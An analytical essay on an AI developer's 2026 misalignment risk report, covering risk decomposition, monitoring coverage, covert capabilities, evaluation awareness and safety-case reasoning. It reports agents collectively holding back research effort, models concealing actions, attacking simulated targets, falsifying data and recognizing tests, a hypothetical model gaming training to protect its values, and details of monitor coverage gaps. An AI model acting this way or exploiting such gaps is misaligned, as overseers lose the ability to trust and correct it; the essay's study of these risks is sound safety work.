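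In the worked example, deployment with safeguards is worth 70 units before subtracting any harm, and a catastrophe does 1,000,000 units of harm. If the model were certainly hostile, deployment would be worthwhile only if the safeguards kept its chance of causing a catastrophe below about one in 14,000. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that it is hostile, the safeguards can fail against a hostile model up to 7 percent of the time. Engineers might be able to show that their safeguards meet the 7 percent limit, but they are far from being able to show that they meet the one in 14,000 limit. Developers therefore have to estimate how likely a model is to have harmful tendencies nobody has observed.

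Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report spends more than 60 pages on such an estimate, mainly for Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

### What counts as misalignment

Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation, not of a whole model. Under the definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would have to find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The computation must also influence the model's output, or plausibly be able to, but nobody has to be able to see it. For example, a model that schemes while writing a harmless-looking answer is misaligned if the scheming affected the answer.

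Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, however much damage they do. Mowshowitz passes on an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. A careless agent might start a group of helper agents with poor instructions, and the helpers might then do harm on purpose. Under the definition, the original agent would be merely incompetent, and only the helpers would be misaligned. Mowshowitz also thinks the focus on deliberate harm leaves out most of what went wrong at OpenAI around the Hugging Face hack, where much of the damage, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, was incidental.

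Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model with wide access inside an organization could make a later catastrophe more likely. The model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. It could use code or training data to help later misaligned models. It could escape, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could undermine the work of other AI developers or the decisions of governments.

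### How the risk breaks down

Let *R* be the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, leaving out whatever harm the developer manages to prevent. Anthropic divides it into three parts:

*R* = *R*(listed) + *R*(unlisted) + *R*(engineered)

*R*(listed) is the harm from misalignment that arises unintentionally in training and works through one of the eight pathways. *R*(unlisted) is the harm from such misalignment by any other route. *R*(engineered) is the harm from misalignment that a person or another AI system created on purpose, for instance by planting text in the training data.

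Most of the analysis concerns the listed pathways, which Anthropic divides again:

*R*(listed) = *R*(known) + *R*(pervasive) + *R*(context)

*R*(known) covers misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists, usually because someone has seen examples. *R*(pervasive) covers unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. *R*(context) covers unknown misalignment that appears only under conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss.

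The two unknown terms include only *severe* misalignment, meaning misalignment that could contribute to one of the eight pathways. Suppose a model flatters users who write in rhyme, and nobody has noticed. This tendency can't plausibly spoil safety research or help a model escape, so it isn't included in the sum, and developers can tolerate not knowing about it. Sorting unknowns this way saves effort, but it relies on the list of pathways being complete. An unnoticed tendency that could do harm by a ninth route would not count as severe, and only *R*(unlisted) would cover it.

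Each of the three terms is a product:

*R*(term) = *p* × *h* × *u*

Here *p* is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm Anthropic fails to prevent. The table simplifies Anthropic's ratings.

| Kind of misalignment | *p* (it occurs) | *h* (harm if it does) | *u* (share not prevented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
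| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, with less confidence | Low | Low |

Some invented numbers show how the risks from three kinds of misalignment can compare. Each risk is the chance that the misalignment exists, times the chance that it causes a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, times the chance that intervention fails. Known misalignment might contribute 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, context-dependent misalignment 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001, and pervasive misalignment 0.005 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0005. Pervasive misalignment would then be the largest risk despite being the least likely to exist, because a model misaligned nearly everywhere could do more harm and would be harder to stop.

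Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities, which are true by definition but help only if somebody can estimate the parts. They do at least let a critic say which part is wrong. Mowshowitz disputes *u* for pervasive misalignment, arguing that if Anthropic had missed misalignment nearly everywhere in a model, it would have badly misunderstood the model, and its countermeasures would probably fail too. The objection is mathematically right, because *u* has to be the share of harm that gets through in a world where the tests have already failed. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example would increase the pervasive term from 0.0005 to 0.0009. But Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm, and relies mainly on *p* being very small.

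### Why Anthropic thinks the terms are small

Anthropic argues that the misaligned behavior it has seen came from models trying to do well at their task, and says it has seen no sign of covert misalignment. It also says that holding back effort is inherently hard to detect. When it set the rating, Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise with Mythos 5. It published its assessment of them two months later, in October.

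For unknown pervasive misalignment, it gives four grounds:

- Earlier Claude models, which it trained in similar ways, showed nothing of the kind.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be broadly misaligned, the bad behavior wasn't subtle, so testers should notice an accidental case.
- A model is unlikely to start misbehaving in deployment if it never showed similar behavior in training.
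- Anthropic's alignment assessment, its set of tests and audits of a model's tendencies, gave such misalignment many chances to appear, and it didn't.

Anthropic describes the conclusion from each ground as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but its overall claim is "very unlikely". Whether the grounds justify the stronger claim depends on how independent they are. Suppose the odds start even, and each ground is three times as probable if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. Four independent grounds would reduce the probability of misalignment from 50 percent to about 1 percent. If all four rest only on the fact that nobody has caught a Claude model doing this, the probability falls only to 25 percent. The actual degree of independence is presumably somewhere in between, since the experiments with deliberate training are separate evidence, but the record of earlier models and the alignment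 assessment share many of the same methods.

The record of earlier models would also be a poor guide if tendencies change suddenly as models grow more capable, which Anthropic lists as a limitation. Mowshowitz expects such changes. A model that understands a bad strategy would fail has a reason not to try it, so it may be able to misbehave successfully well before it first tries.

For unknown context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic makes similar arguments with less confidence. It adds that causing a catastrophe would require a model to get many things right, which current models aren't capable enough to do. Mowshowitz thinks this conclusion is probably true but weakly supported, mostly by Anthropic's experience so far. Mowshowitz also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because a model might be misaligned whenever it is confident that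 nobody is testing it.

### How many attempts a monitor needs to see

Anthropic argues for a low *u* in four steps. A model that tried to do harm would probably have to try several times. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, and the monitors would probably detect at least one. Staff could then stop the harm.

Suppose monitors cover a quarter of a model's attempts and catch half of what they cover, so each attempt has a 12.5 percent chance of exposure. The chance of catching at least one of *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.875ⁿ, which is 93 percent for 20 attempts but 12.5 percent for one. The argument is therefore much stronger for slow sabotage than for something a model could finish in one attempt. Anthropic treats irreversible harms separately. There too it argues that it would detect and contain an escape or unauthorized copy in time, but Mowshowitz sees no reason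 to presume that an escape by Model 2 would turn out well.

The calculation also assumes that the model can't tell which attempts the monitors cover. According to Mowshowitz's summary, one monitor reads the reasoning and output of the most common agent tools for most employees, along with 5 percent of some other tool use. Another reads a quarter of the exchanges in common coding tools in which an action might have a serious effect. A further stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. Researchers then read about 50 cases a week. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps, though its models didn't name the main weaknesses when staff asked them to guess.

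Anthropic makes a separate argument about models holding back effort. It reasons that a moderate slowdown in safety research would do no critical harm, that people would notice a severe one, and that researchers remain skeptical of what models produce. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about software practice, discusses this argument alongside an incident that the company disclosed. Several Claude agents were searching for training data that looked harmless but would make a model misaligned. One agent decided that this came too close to helping people evade safety monitoring. It stopped looking for new techniques, kept polishing old ones, and recorded its decision in a notebook that all the agents shared. Other agents then did the same. The automated scores still looked normal, and three days passed before a person wondered about the slow progress and opened the notebook.

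The incident partly supports Anthropic's position, since a person noticed the delay and nothing terrible had happened. But the agents had written their reasons in plain language where anyone could read them, which a model trying to hide its reluctance would not have done.

### The claim that carries most of the weight

Anthropic accepts that many of these arguments would fail if its Claim 1 were false. Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, which are abilities to deliberately undermine the methods people use to evaluate a model and control its behavior. Anthropic's evidence, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, is that its models are bad at complex reasoning that they don't write out, at keeping relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at choosing when to misbehave.

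Claim 1 matters so much because most of the other evidence is that nobody has found a Claude model working toward a hidden harmful goal. This is strong evidence that no such goal exists if a model with one would almost certainly have revealed it, but very weak evidence if the model could have hidden it.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let *q* be the probability of misalignment before anyone looks, and let *s* be the chance that a misaligned model would have shown signs that somebody noticed. Assuming no false alarms, the probability of misalignment after a clean record is:

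*q*(1 − *s*) / [*q*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *q*]

With *q* at 10 percent, the result varies a good deal:

| Assumption | *s* | Probability after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model leaves signs 95 percent of the time, and staff notice them all | 95% | 0.6% |
| The same, but with a 10 percent chance that the model can hide completely | 85.5% | 1.6% |
| Signs appear 95 percent of the time, but staff see only half of them | 47.5% | 5.5% |

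A modest doubt about whether the model has covert capabilities nearly triples the remaining probability. More than two thirds of it then comes from the possibility that the model can hide. More tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it, but better evidence for Claim 1 would.

METR (2026) provides some outside support. One of METR's researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to beat the monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat, because these models have to do much of their planning in writing.

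This conclusion is only as reliable as the models' written reasoning. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a mistake that repeatedly exposed models' reasoning to the systems that score them during reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. The exposure was highest for Claude Mythos Preview, at 5.1 percent, compared with 0.2 to 2.7 percent for other models. Mythos Preview was also noticeably better at concealing forbidden behavior from monitors that could read its reasoning. One model is too few to show that the exposure caused this, but it is the result one would expect if it did.

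The evidence for Claim 1 is also partly circular. Testers measure covert capabilities by asking models to hide things, and a model that was very good at hiding things might do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz still thinks the claim is probably true for now, and that seems the better reading. It would be strange for a model to appear hopeless at every ordinary form of concealment because it was skilled enough to fake this consistently, though it will become less strange as models improve.

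A model's inability to hide misbehavior helps only if someone checks what it did. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic didn't notice the break-ins during its own hacking tests until events at OpenAI led it to search the old transcripts. That failure belongs in the last row of the table because Anthropic already had the evidence. Anthropic later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged. The search found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. Because it found the known incidents, its failure to find others is much stronger evidence than the lack of reports before anyone searched.

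### Pathways nobody listed

The weakest part of the argument corresponds to *r*, the chance in the earlier example of a catastrophe through behavior that isn't on the developer's list. Anthropic's Claim 7 is that its threat modeling is sufficient. The support for this claim is essentially that the company thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these eight pathways.

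Mowshowitz considers the list useful and necessary but not good enough for this purpose. If developers write down eight dangers and then design a defense against each, their success with those eight is weak evidence that they could handle a ninth. It would be stronger evidence if the eight were a "held out test set", meaning dangers that nobody had in mind when designing the defenses.

In Anthropic's defense, the pathways are broad, and a catastrophe that began inside an AI company would probably involve at least one of them, such as corrupted research or an escaped model. The monitors also watch for more than the eight pathways. According to Mowshowitz, they look for deception, serious violations of what a user wanted, sabotage of the assigned task, and attempts to make a model's work harder to observe. A monitor can catch deception even when nobody has worked out where the deception would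 lead.

But the same list-making leaves gaps in the monitoring. It skips steps in which the model uses no tools, on the assumption that they can't be dangerous, so it could miss planning and attempts to persuade a user. Mowshowitz suggests checking at least a few examples of everything and adding a category for behavior the monitor can't interpret. The second suggestion seems especially good because it gives staff a chance to find a kind of behavior before anyone has named it. It would take little effort to try, although most of the puzzling cases would turn out to be harmless.

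On engineered misalignment, Anthropic argues that it would be hard to plant a capable hidden flaw without detection, and that few people who could do it would want a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose, such as giving their own company an advantage, and the model might generalize from it in a much worse direction. This reply weakens the argument about motives but doesn't affect the one about difficulty.

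Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic concedes versions of several objections but keeps its conclusions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the concessions should have changed those conclusions. Even *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's report.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had made similar assessments since 2025, when it published a pilot report as practice for possible future obligations.

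| Assessment | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Sabotage report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| Update, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Anthropic's arguments changed more than its ratings. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) was strongly reassured about harms that would require a model to work very reliably for a long time without detection. In its *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic relied on experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment. It also argued that Opus 4.6 could not undermine that assessment, partly because the model was unreliable at complex tasks. In its general Risk Report in February, Anthropic followed much the same outline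 and still treated the threat as "sabotage". By April, it reported that Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively concealed what they did.

Unreliability could only be a temporary reassurance, since developers work hard to eliminate it. Claim 1 relies instead on a narrower weakness, which is that the model is bad at hiding its intentions. A model can have that weakness and still be excellent at complex work, so the argument can survive some improvement in ability. The August decomposition also allows for misalignment that Anthropic knows about, whereas the February reports relied on the absence of dangerous, coherent goals.

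In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the hacking incidents, but said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". The uncertainty extended beyond misalignment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident than before in part of its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

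A developer can be right to raise a risk rating even when none of its arguments has failed. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent if the developer's reasoning is sound and 3 percent if it contains a serious mistake. If there is a 2 percent chance of a mistake, the overall risk is about 0.16 percent. Some models then do things the developer didn't expect, which raises the estimated chance of a mistake to 10 percent. The overall risk more than doubles, to 0.39 percent, even though the reasoning itself hasn't changed.

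On this view, Anthropic was right to raise the rating but wrong to describe the increase as extra caution. A developer's estimate should already include the chance that its argument is wrong. If it does, the higher figure is the estimate, and the lower one is what the risk would be if the argument were correct. Anthropic would have been clearer if it had published both figures.

Mowshowitz agrees with the move to "low" but doesn't think "very low" was still defensible. In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as low, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could answer that it used the word loosely in that claim, or that "very low" applied only to the listed pathways, but either answer would show how imprecise the scale is. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium", while still thinking a near-term catastrophe is unlikely.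 This is partly because Mowshowitz had expected stronger arguments and became somewhat less confident after reading these. Mowshowitz also mentions that Anthropic had corrected a "very low" from February, though ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) makes clear that this correction concerned chemical and biological weapons.

### How much a word can say

Anthropic doesn't appear to define "very low", "low" and "medium" strictly, which is a particular problem in a formula that multiplies ratings. For known misalignment, *p* is close to 1, and *h* and *u* are both low. If "low" means 10 percent, the product is about 1 percent, but if it means 1 percent, the product is about 0.01 percent, a hundred times less. In the earlier example, the developer should have withheld the model if the unlisted risk was above about one in 15,400, and "low" could easily describe a risk on either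 side of that threshold.

Unlike numbers, words don't suggest a precision nobody has, and they can still show a direction over time. But the categories are wide. By Anthropic's account, the risk had already risen with Mythos Preview in April, when the rating stayed at "very low". The change in August therefore marks when the company's estimate, which had been rising for some time, crossed an undefined line.

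Even a very rough numerical range would be better than a rating such as "low". Anthropic could say that it thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe through these pathways is between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and that most of the spread comes from doubt about Claim 1. Critics would attack the numbers, but they would be arguing about a specific claim. The company could also say what it would do differently at each rating. Its scaling policy requires a strong argument but no particular rating, so the move from "very low" to "low" doesn't seem to have required any new safeguard by itself.

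Anthropic takes some precautions that don't depend on the rating. Before wider internal use of Model 2, it tried the model in a few places with better controls. The review before that step was short and consisted mainly of discussions among the people responsible. Mowshowitz notes that such reviews draw mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of a model still in training. A limited trial partly makes up for this because staff can watch the model they will be using.

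### An odd answer in training

A developer also must decide how to respond to behavior that may or may not be misalignment. Suppose a model in training has to choose between the answer it believes is right and the answer it thinks the scoring system expects. It reasons that giving the expected answer would prevent training from weakening its honesty. It then seems to set this idea aside but gives the expected answer anyway. The developer looks for a broader pattern of self-preservation and finds none.

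This invented case is hard to place under Anthropic's definition. A computation is misaligned only if it is objectionable and could influence the output. Wanting to stay honest isn't objectionable, but giving an answer believed to be wrong in order to stay honest is at least odd. No one could say with confidence whether the idea influenced the answer either, because the model apparently dismissed it and then acted in line with it. The model might instead have chosen the expected answer just to get a better score.

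If a model reasoned in one episode that it should give the expected answers to avoid being changed, that would show it can reason this way, but almost nothing about how often it does or whether it acts on the reasoning. Delaying a release over this alone would be hard to justify. Ignoring it would be worse, because the same reasoning could protect a bad goal as easily as a good one, and a model that acted on it would produce the kind of clean record that Anthropic's other arguments depend on.

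The question is important, but it is too vague to justify blocking deployment, so the developer could reasonably release the model and build a test of whether models try to protect their goals from training. The test's value depends on what the developer would do with the results. If models protected their goals in one run out of 10,000, the developer might only keep watching. If they did it in one run out of 20, and more often when they believed nobody was reading their reasoning, an argument that relied on something like Claim 1 would be seriously weakened. Writing down such thresholds before running the test would make it harder for the developer to explain away a bad result.

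## What if an unknown undermines the tests themselves?

Some open questions matter mainly because the answers to other questions depend on them. If a model can recognize a test, it may behave well there and differently in real use, so every behavioral result the developer has collected counts for less. The dependencies run roughly as follows, with each answer depending on the one before it:

- Can the model recognize tests? → Does it behave the same way in tests and in real use? → How often will it misbehave after release? → Is the remaining risk acceptable?
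- Can the model do badly on purpose? → Do its scores reflect its real abilities? → Is it below the capability threshold? → Which safeguards does it need?
- Does its written reasoning reveal its plans? → Will monitors notice misbehavior? → Can staff stop it in time? → Is the remaining risk acceptable?

Anthropic's claim that its models have only weak covert capabilities concerns the start of all three lines. By contrast, hardly anything depends on why a model overuses a certain word.

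A small doubt about whether a test can be trusted can make a good test worthless. In the worked example, a test that detected the dangerous capability 99 percent of the time was worth about 21 units, because a clean result justified deploying without safeguards. If there is a 10 percent chance that a model with the capability would recognize the test and hide what it can do, the test detects the capability only about 89 percent of the time. A clean result then lowers the probability that the model has the capability to about 0.6 percent, still above the 0.3 percent limit for deploying without safeguards. The developer should add safeguards whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. It is worth something only if the chance of hiding is below about 4 percent.

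### How much a clean record can prove

After *n* clean runs, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of misbehavior is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean record, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is only 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*)ⁿ is about −*np*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developer needs about three million clean runs. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 4.7 million runs in all.

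The rule holds only if the runs are independent, and often they aren't. For its audit of Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model released in June 2026, Anthropic used about 1,450 scenarios and investigated each one twice. If a behavior depends mostly on the scenario, the second investigation adds little information. A clean record would then rule out only rates above about one in 480, rather than the one in 970 that 2,900 independent investigations would support. Even that limit would apply only to situations like the ones tested. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores reflect its choice of scenarios, so they are useful mainly for comparing models.

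The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, because no number of clean runs in one setting can rule out harmful actions in a different one. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden target in OpenAI's hacking tests. The UK's AISI then tested it in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra took harmful actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited using it.

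### Why more testing stops helping

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing alone can't show that complex software is extremely reliable. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later testing improves reliability less. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

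A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. To be confident that it hasn't, engineers have to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. This problem is harder for AI developers because retraining a model to correct one behavior can change others, so failure-free runs from before the retraining are weaker evidence about how the retrained model will behave.

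Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give a simple version of the limit. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is about 50 percent. Regulators can still approve aircraft because engineers know more than that. If engineers are already 95 percent confident that the software has no critical faults, *n* hours without failure justify expecting about 10*n* more. A few aircraft can then fly for a few months, and that experience can be used to justify more flying.

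An AI developer can copy the last step by releasing a model gradually, but it starts with much less confidence. The engineers' confidence comes from a nearly complete understanding of how their system works, and nobody understands a large language model that well.

The number of runs may not be the main limit for AI models, since developers can run many tests automatically. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. It then matters more whether engineers can trust the test environment and the *oracle*, which is whatever decides if a run has passed.

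AI developers often use another model as the oracle that judges test results, as Anthropic did when Claude Mythos Preview judged Sonnet 5's transcripts. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses invented numbers to show the effect of a poor oracle. In its example, a correct program passes its tests 98.5 percent of the time, but an incorrect one also passes 33 percent of the time, so a pass only about triples the odds that the program is correct. Engineers can improve the oracle by first checking that the specification is clear enough to test against. An incorrect program then passes only 13 percent of the time, and a pass raises the odds more than sevenfold.

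Random errors in testing are fairly easy to overcome. If a judge misses half of all failures at random, the developer can run twice as many tests. But running more tests won't reveal a kind of failure that the judge always misses.

The same is true of a model that recognizes tests and always behaves well in them. If it recognizes a random half of three million tests, 1.5 million remain informative, and the limit rises only from one in a million to two in a million. If it recognizes 99.9 percent of the tests for one grave behavior, only 3,000 of three million such tests remain informative, and the limit is one in 1,000.

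### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Because testing is usually not enough, developers of critical software combine it with other evidence in a structured argument, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes. But that argument can be wrong too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

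P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

A risk assessment normally gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is right. Suppose an argument puts that chance at one in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. Then:

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

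The risk is about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the figure in the argument. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer refined the argument until it gave one in a trillion, the risk would hardly change, but halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

A 1 percent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff know that a mistake can kill, yet they get the dose wrong roughly 1 to 2 percent of the times they give a drug.

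They also break down the chance that an argument is sound into the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model analysts build from it fits the problem, and that the calculations are correct. If these chances are 99, 95 and 99 percent, the argument has about a 93 percent chance of being sound.

In the worked example, the developer could accept up to a one in 15,400 chance of catastrophe from unlisted behavior. Suppose the developer has an argument that the chance is one in a billion, but thinks it would be one in 1,000 if the argument were flawed. With a 1 percent chance of a flaw, safeguarded deployment is worth 65 − 10 = 55 units. With a 7 percent chance, it is worth 65 − 70 = −5 units, and the developer should withhold the model. The decision depends on how reliable the argument is, even though one in a billion is far below the limit.

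When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, correcting a flaw in it will nearly always raise the estimate, because there is almost no room below. Ord and colleagues accept that correcting an ordinary estimate could just as well lower it. They also argue that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, even though every argument might be flawed. If each has a 1 percent chance of a flaw, both are flawed only once in 10,000 cases, and the risk in the example falls to about one in 10 million.

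That reply depends heavily on the two arguments being independent. If the second argument is flawed in half of the cases where the first one is, the risk falls only to about one in 200,000. Two sets of behavioral tests are far from independent if the model can recognize both.

The formula's weakness is that P(*X* | not *A*) is usually a guess. A developer can still use the formula to see where more work would help, because refining a figure of one in a billion isn't worthwhile under any plausible guess.

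### Models that notice tests

Developers reported in 2026 that their models were more likely than earlier ones to mention being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue each one with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the staff's original work was 0.76 percent, so models occasionally suspect a test when there isn't one.

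Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found much higher rates of awareness of being tested when it tested Astra for deception and sabotage. At one high reasoning setting, the rate was 41.1 percent for Astra and 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5, and it reached 50.6 percent when Astra reasoned for as long as possible. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the falsification rate with that prompt at about one in 6,700. But Apollo had tested Astra for only three days, and given the high rates of awareness, it concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

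Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of being tested in about 6 percent of its audit transcripts, a substantial increase. These were generally the most extreme scenarios, so this awareness probably weakens the tests for the worst behaviors the most. The 6 percent includes only awareness the model put in writing. Anthropic also found that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, so the model probably recognizes many more tests than it mentions.

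Whether a model recognizes a test matters to the developer only if recognizing it changes what the model does. Anthropic says the effects on behavior have been modest so far.

In a more specific comparison, OpenAI flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without asking, in simulated coding work. Astra got 34 flags, 53 percent fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still got about 57 percent fewer. If Astra had behaved better only when it noticed a test, the improvement should have shrunk. This is good evidence about ordinary coding but much weaker evidence about sabotage, and it doesn't cover tests that the models recognized without mentioning it.

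Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's exercise, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, it is less dangerous than the exercise suggests. AISI doesn't yet know whether that is the case. But models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before exceeding their instructions. A model that is careless whenever it suspects a test can therefore still do real damage.

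### Reasoning that reveals less

*Monitorability* is how well people or other models can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, mainly because Astra tends to write less of it. Astra is also better at controlling the form of its reasoning when asked, for example by writing only in lowercase. Among passages of similar length, it followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. A model that can control its reasoning this well may also be able to make it misleading.

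Lower monitorability makes other results less reliable. In the coding simulation, OpenAI used a model's written reasoning to judge whether it had misbehaved. Suppose this method caught 80 percent of Sol's misbehavior but only 40 percent of Astra's (both rates are invented). Sol's 73 flags would then represent about 91 real cases and Astra's 34 would represent 85, so most of the apparent improvement would disappear.

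That is probably too pessimistic, because Astra also did better than Sol in tests that measure results. In simulated office work, 3.4 percent of Astra's runs ended in a bad outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, compared with 18.8 percent of Sol's.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds two reasons not to be alarmed. The findings come largely from tests in which staff told Astra to avoid detection. The company has also seen no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so misbehavior that takes a lot of thought should still be visible. But both reasons apply to current models, and OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra has become so much better at controlling its reasoning.

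In the system card, OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. That would make monitorability a blocking unknown for later models. The card doesn't give the limit, so outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed it.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI retired two tests of whether models resist instructions hidden in outside text because recent models had saturated them. Astra scored 99.99 percent on a newer test of whether users can override a developer's instructions. OpenAI also thinks HealthBench, a test of medical answers that is little more than a year old, is approaching the point where differences between the best models' scores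 are mostly noise.

A nearly perfect score is at least good news on a safety test, but on a test of dangerous capability it means that the developer can no longer use the test to measure how capable its models are. Suppose one model gets 95 questions out of 100 right and its successor gets 99. The successor might be slightly more capable or far more capable, and the developer can't use the test to rule out that it has reached the next threshold. Anthropic had this problem with Model 2.

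Developers then have to rely more on weaker evidence, such as surveys of their own staff. Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to support the claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In a review of that section of the report published in May, METR concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the claim.

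METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the miscounted answer was an error of calculation, and the overlooked possibility was a fault in the model of the problem.

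METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Even when an argument is flawed, other evidence can keep P(*X* | not *A*) low. But the evidence METR relied on appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, so it couldn't have supported the original decision. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

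### Which doubts may stay open

In a safety case, a *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. A transcript in which a model sabotages its developer's work would rebut the claim that it never does so. Evaluation awareness undercuts the claim because it weakens the reasons for believing that the model is safe, without showing that the model is dangerous.

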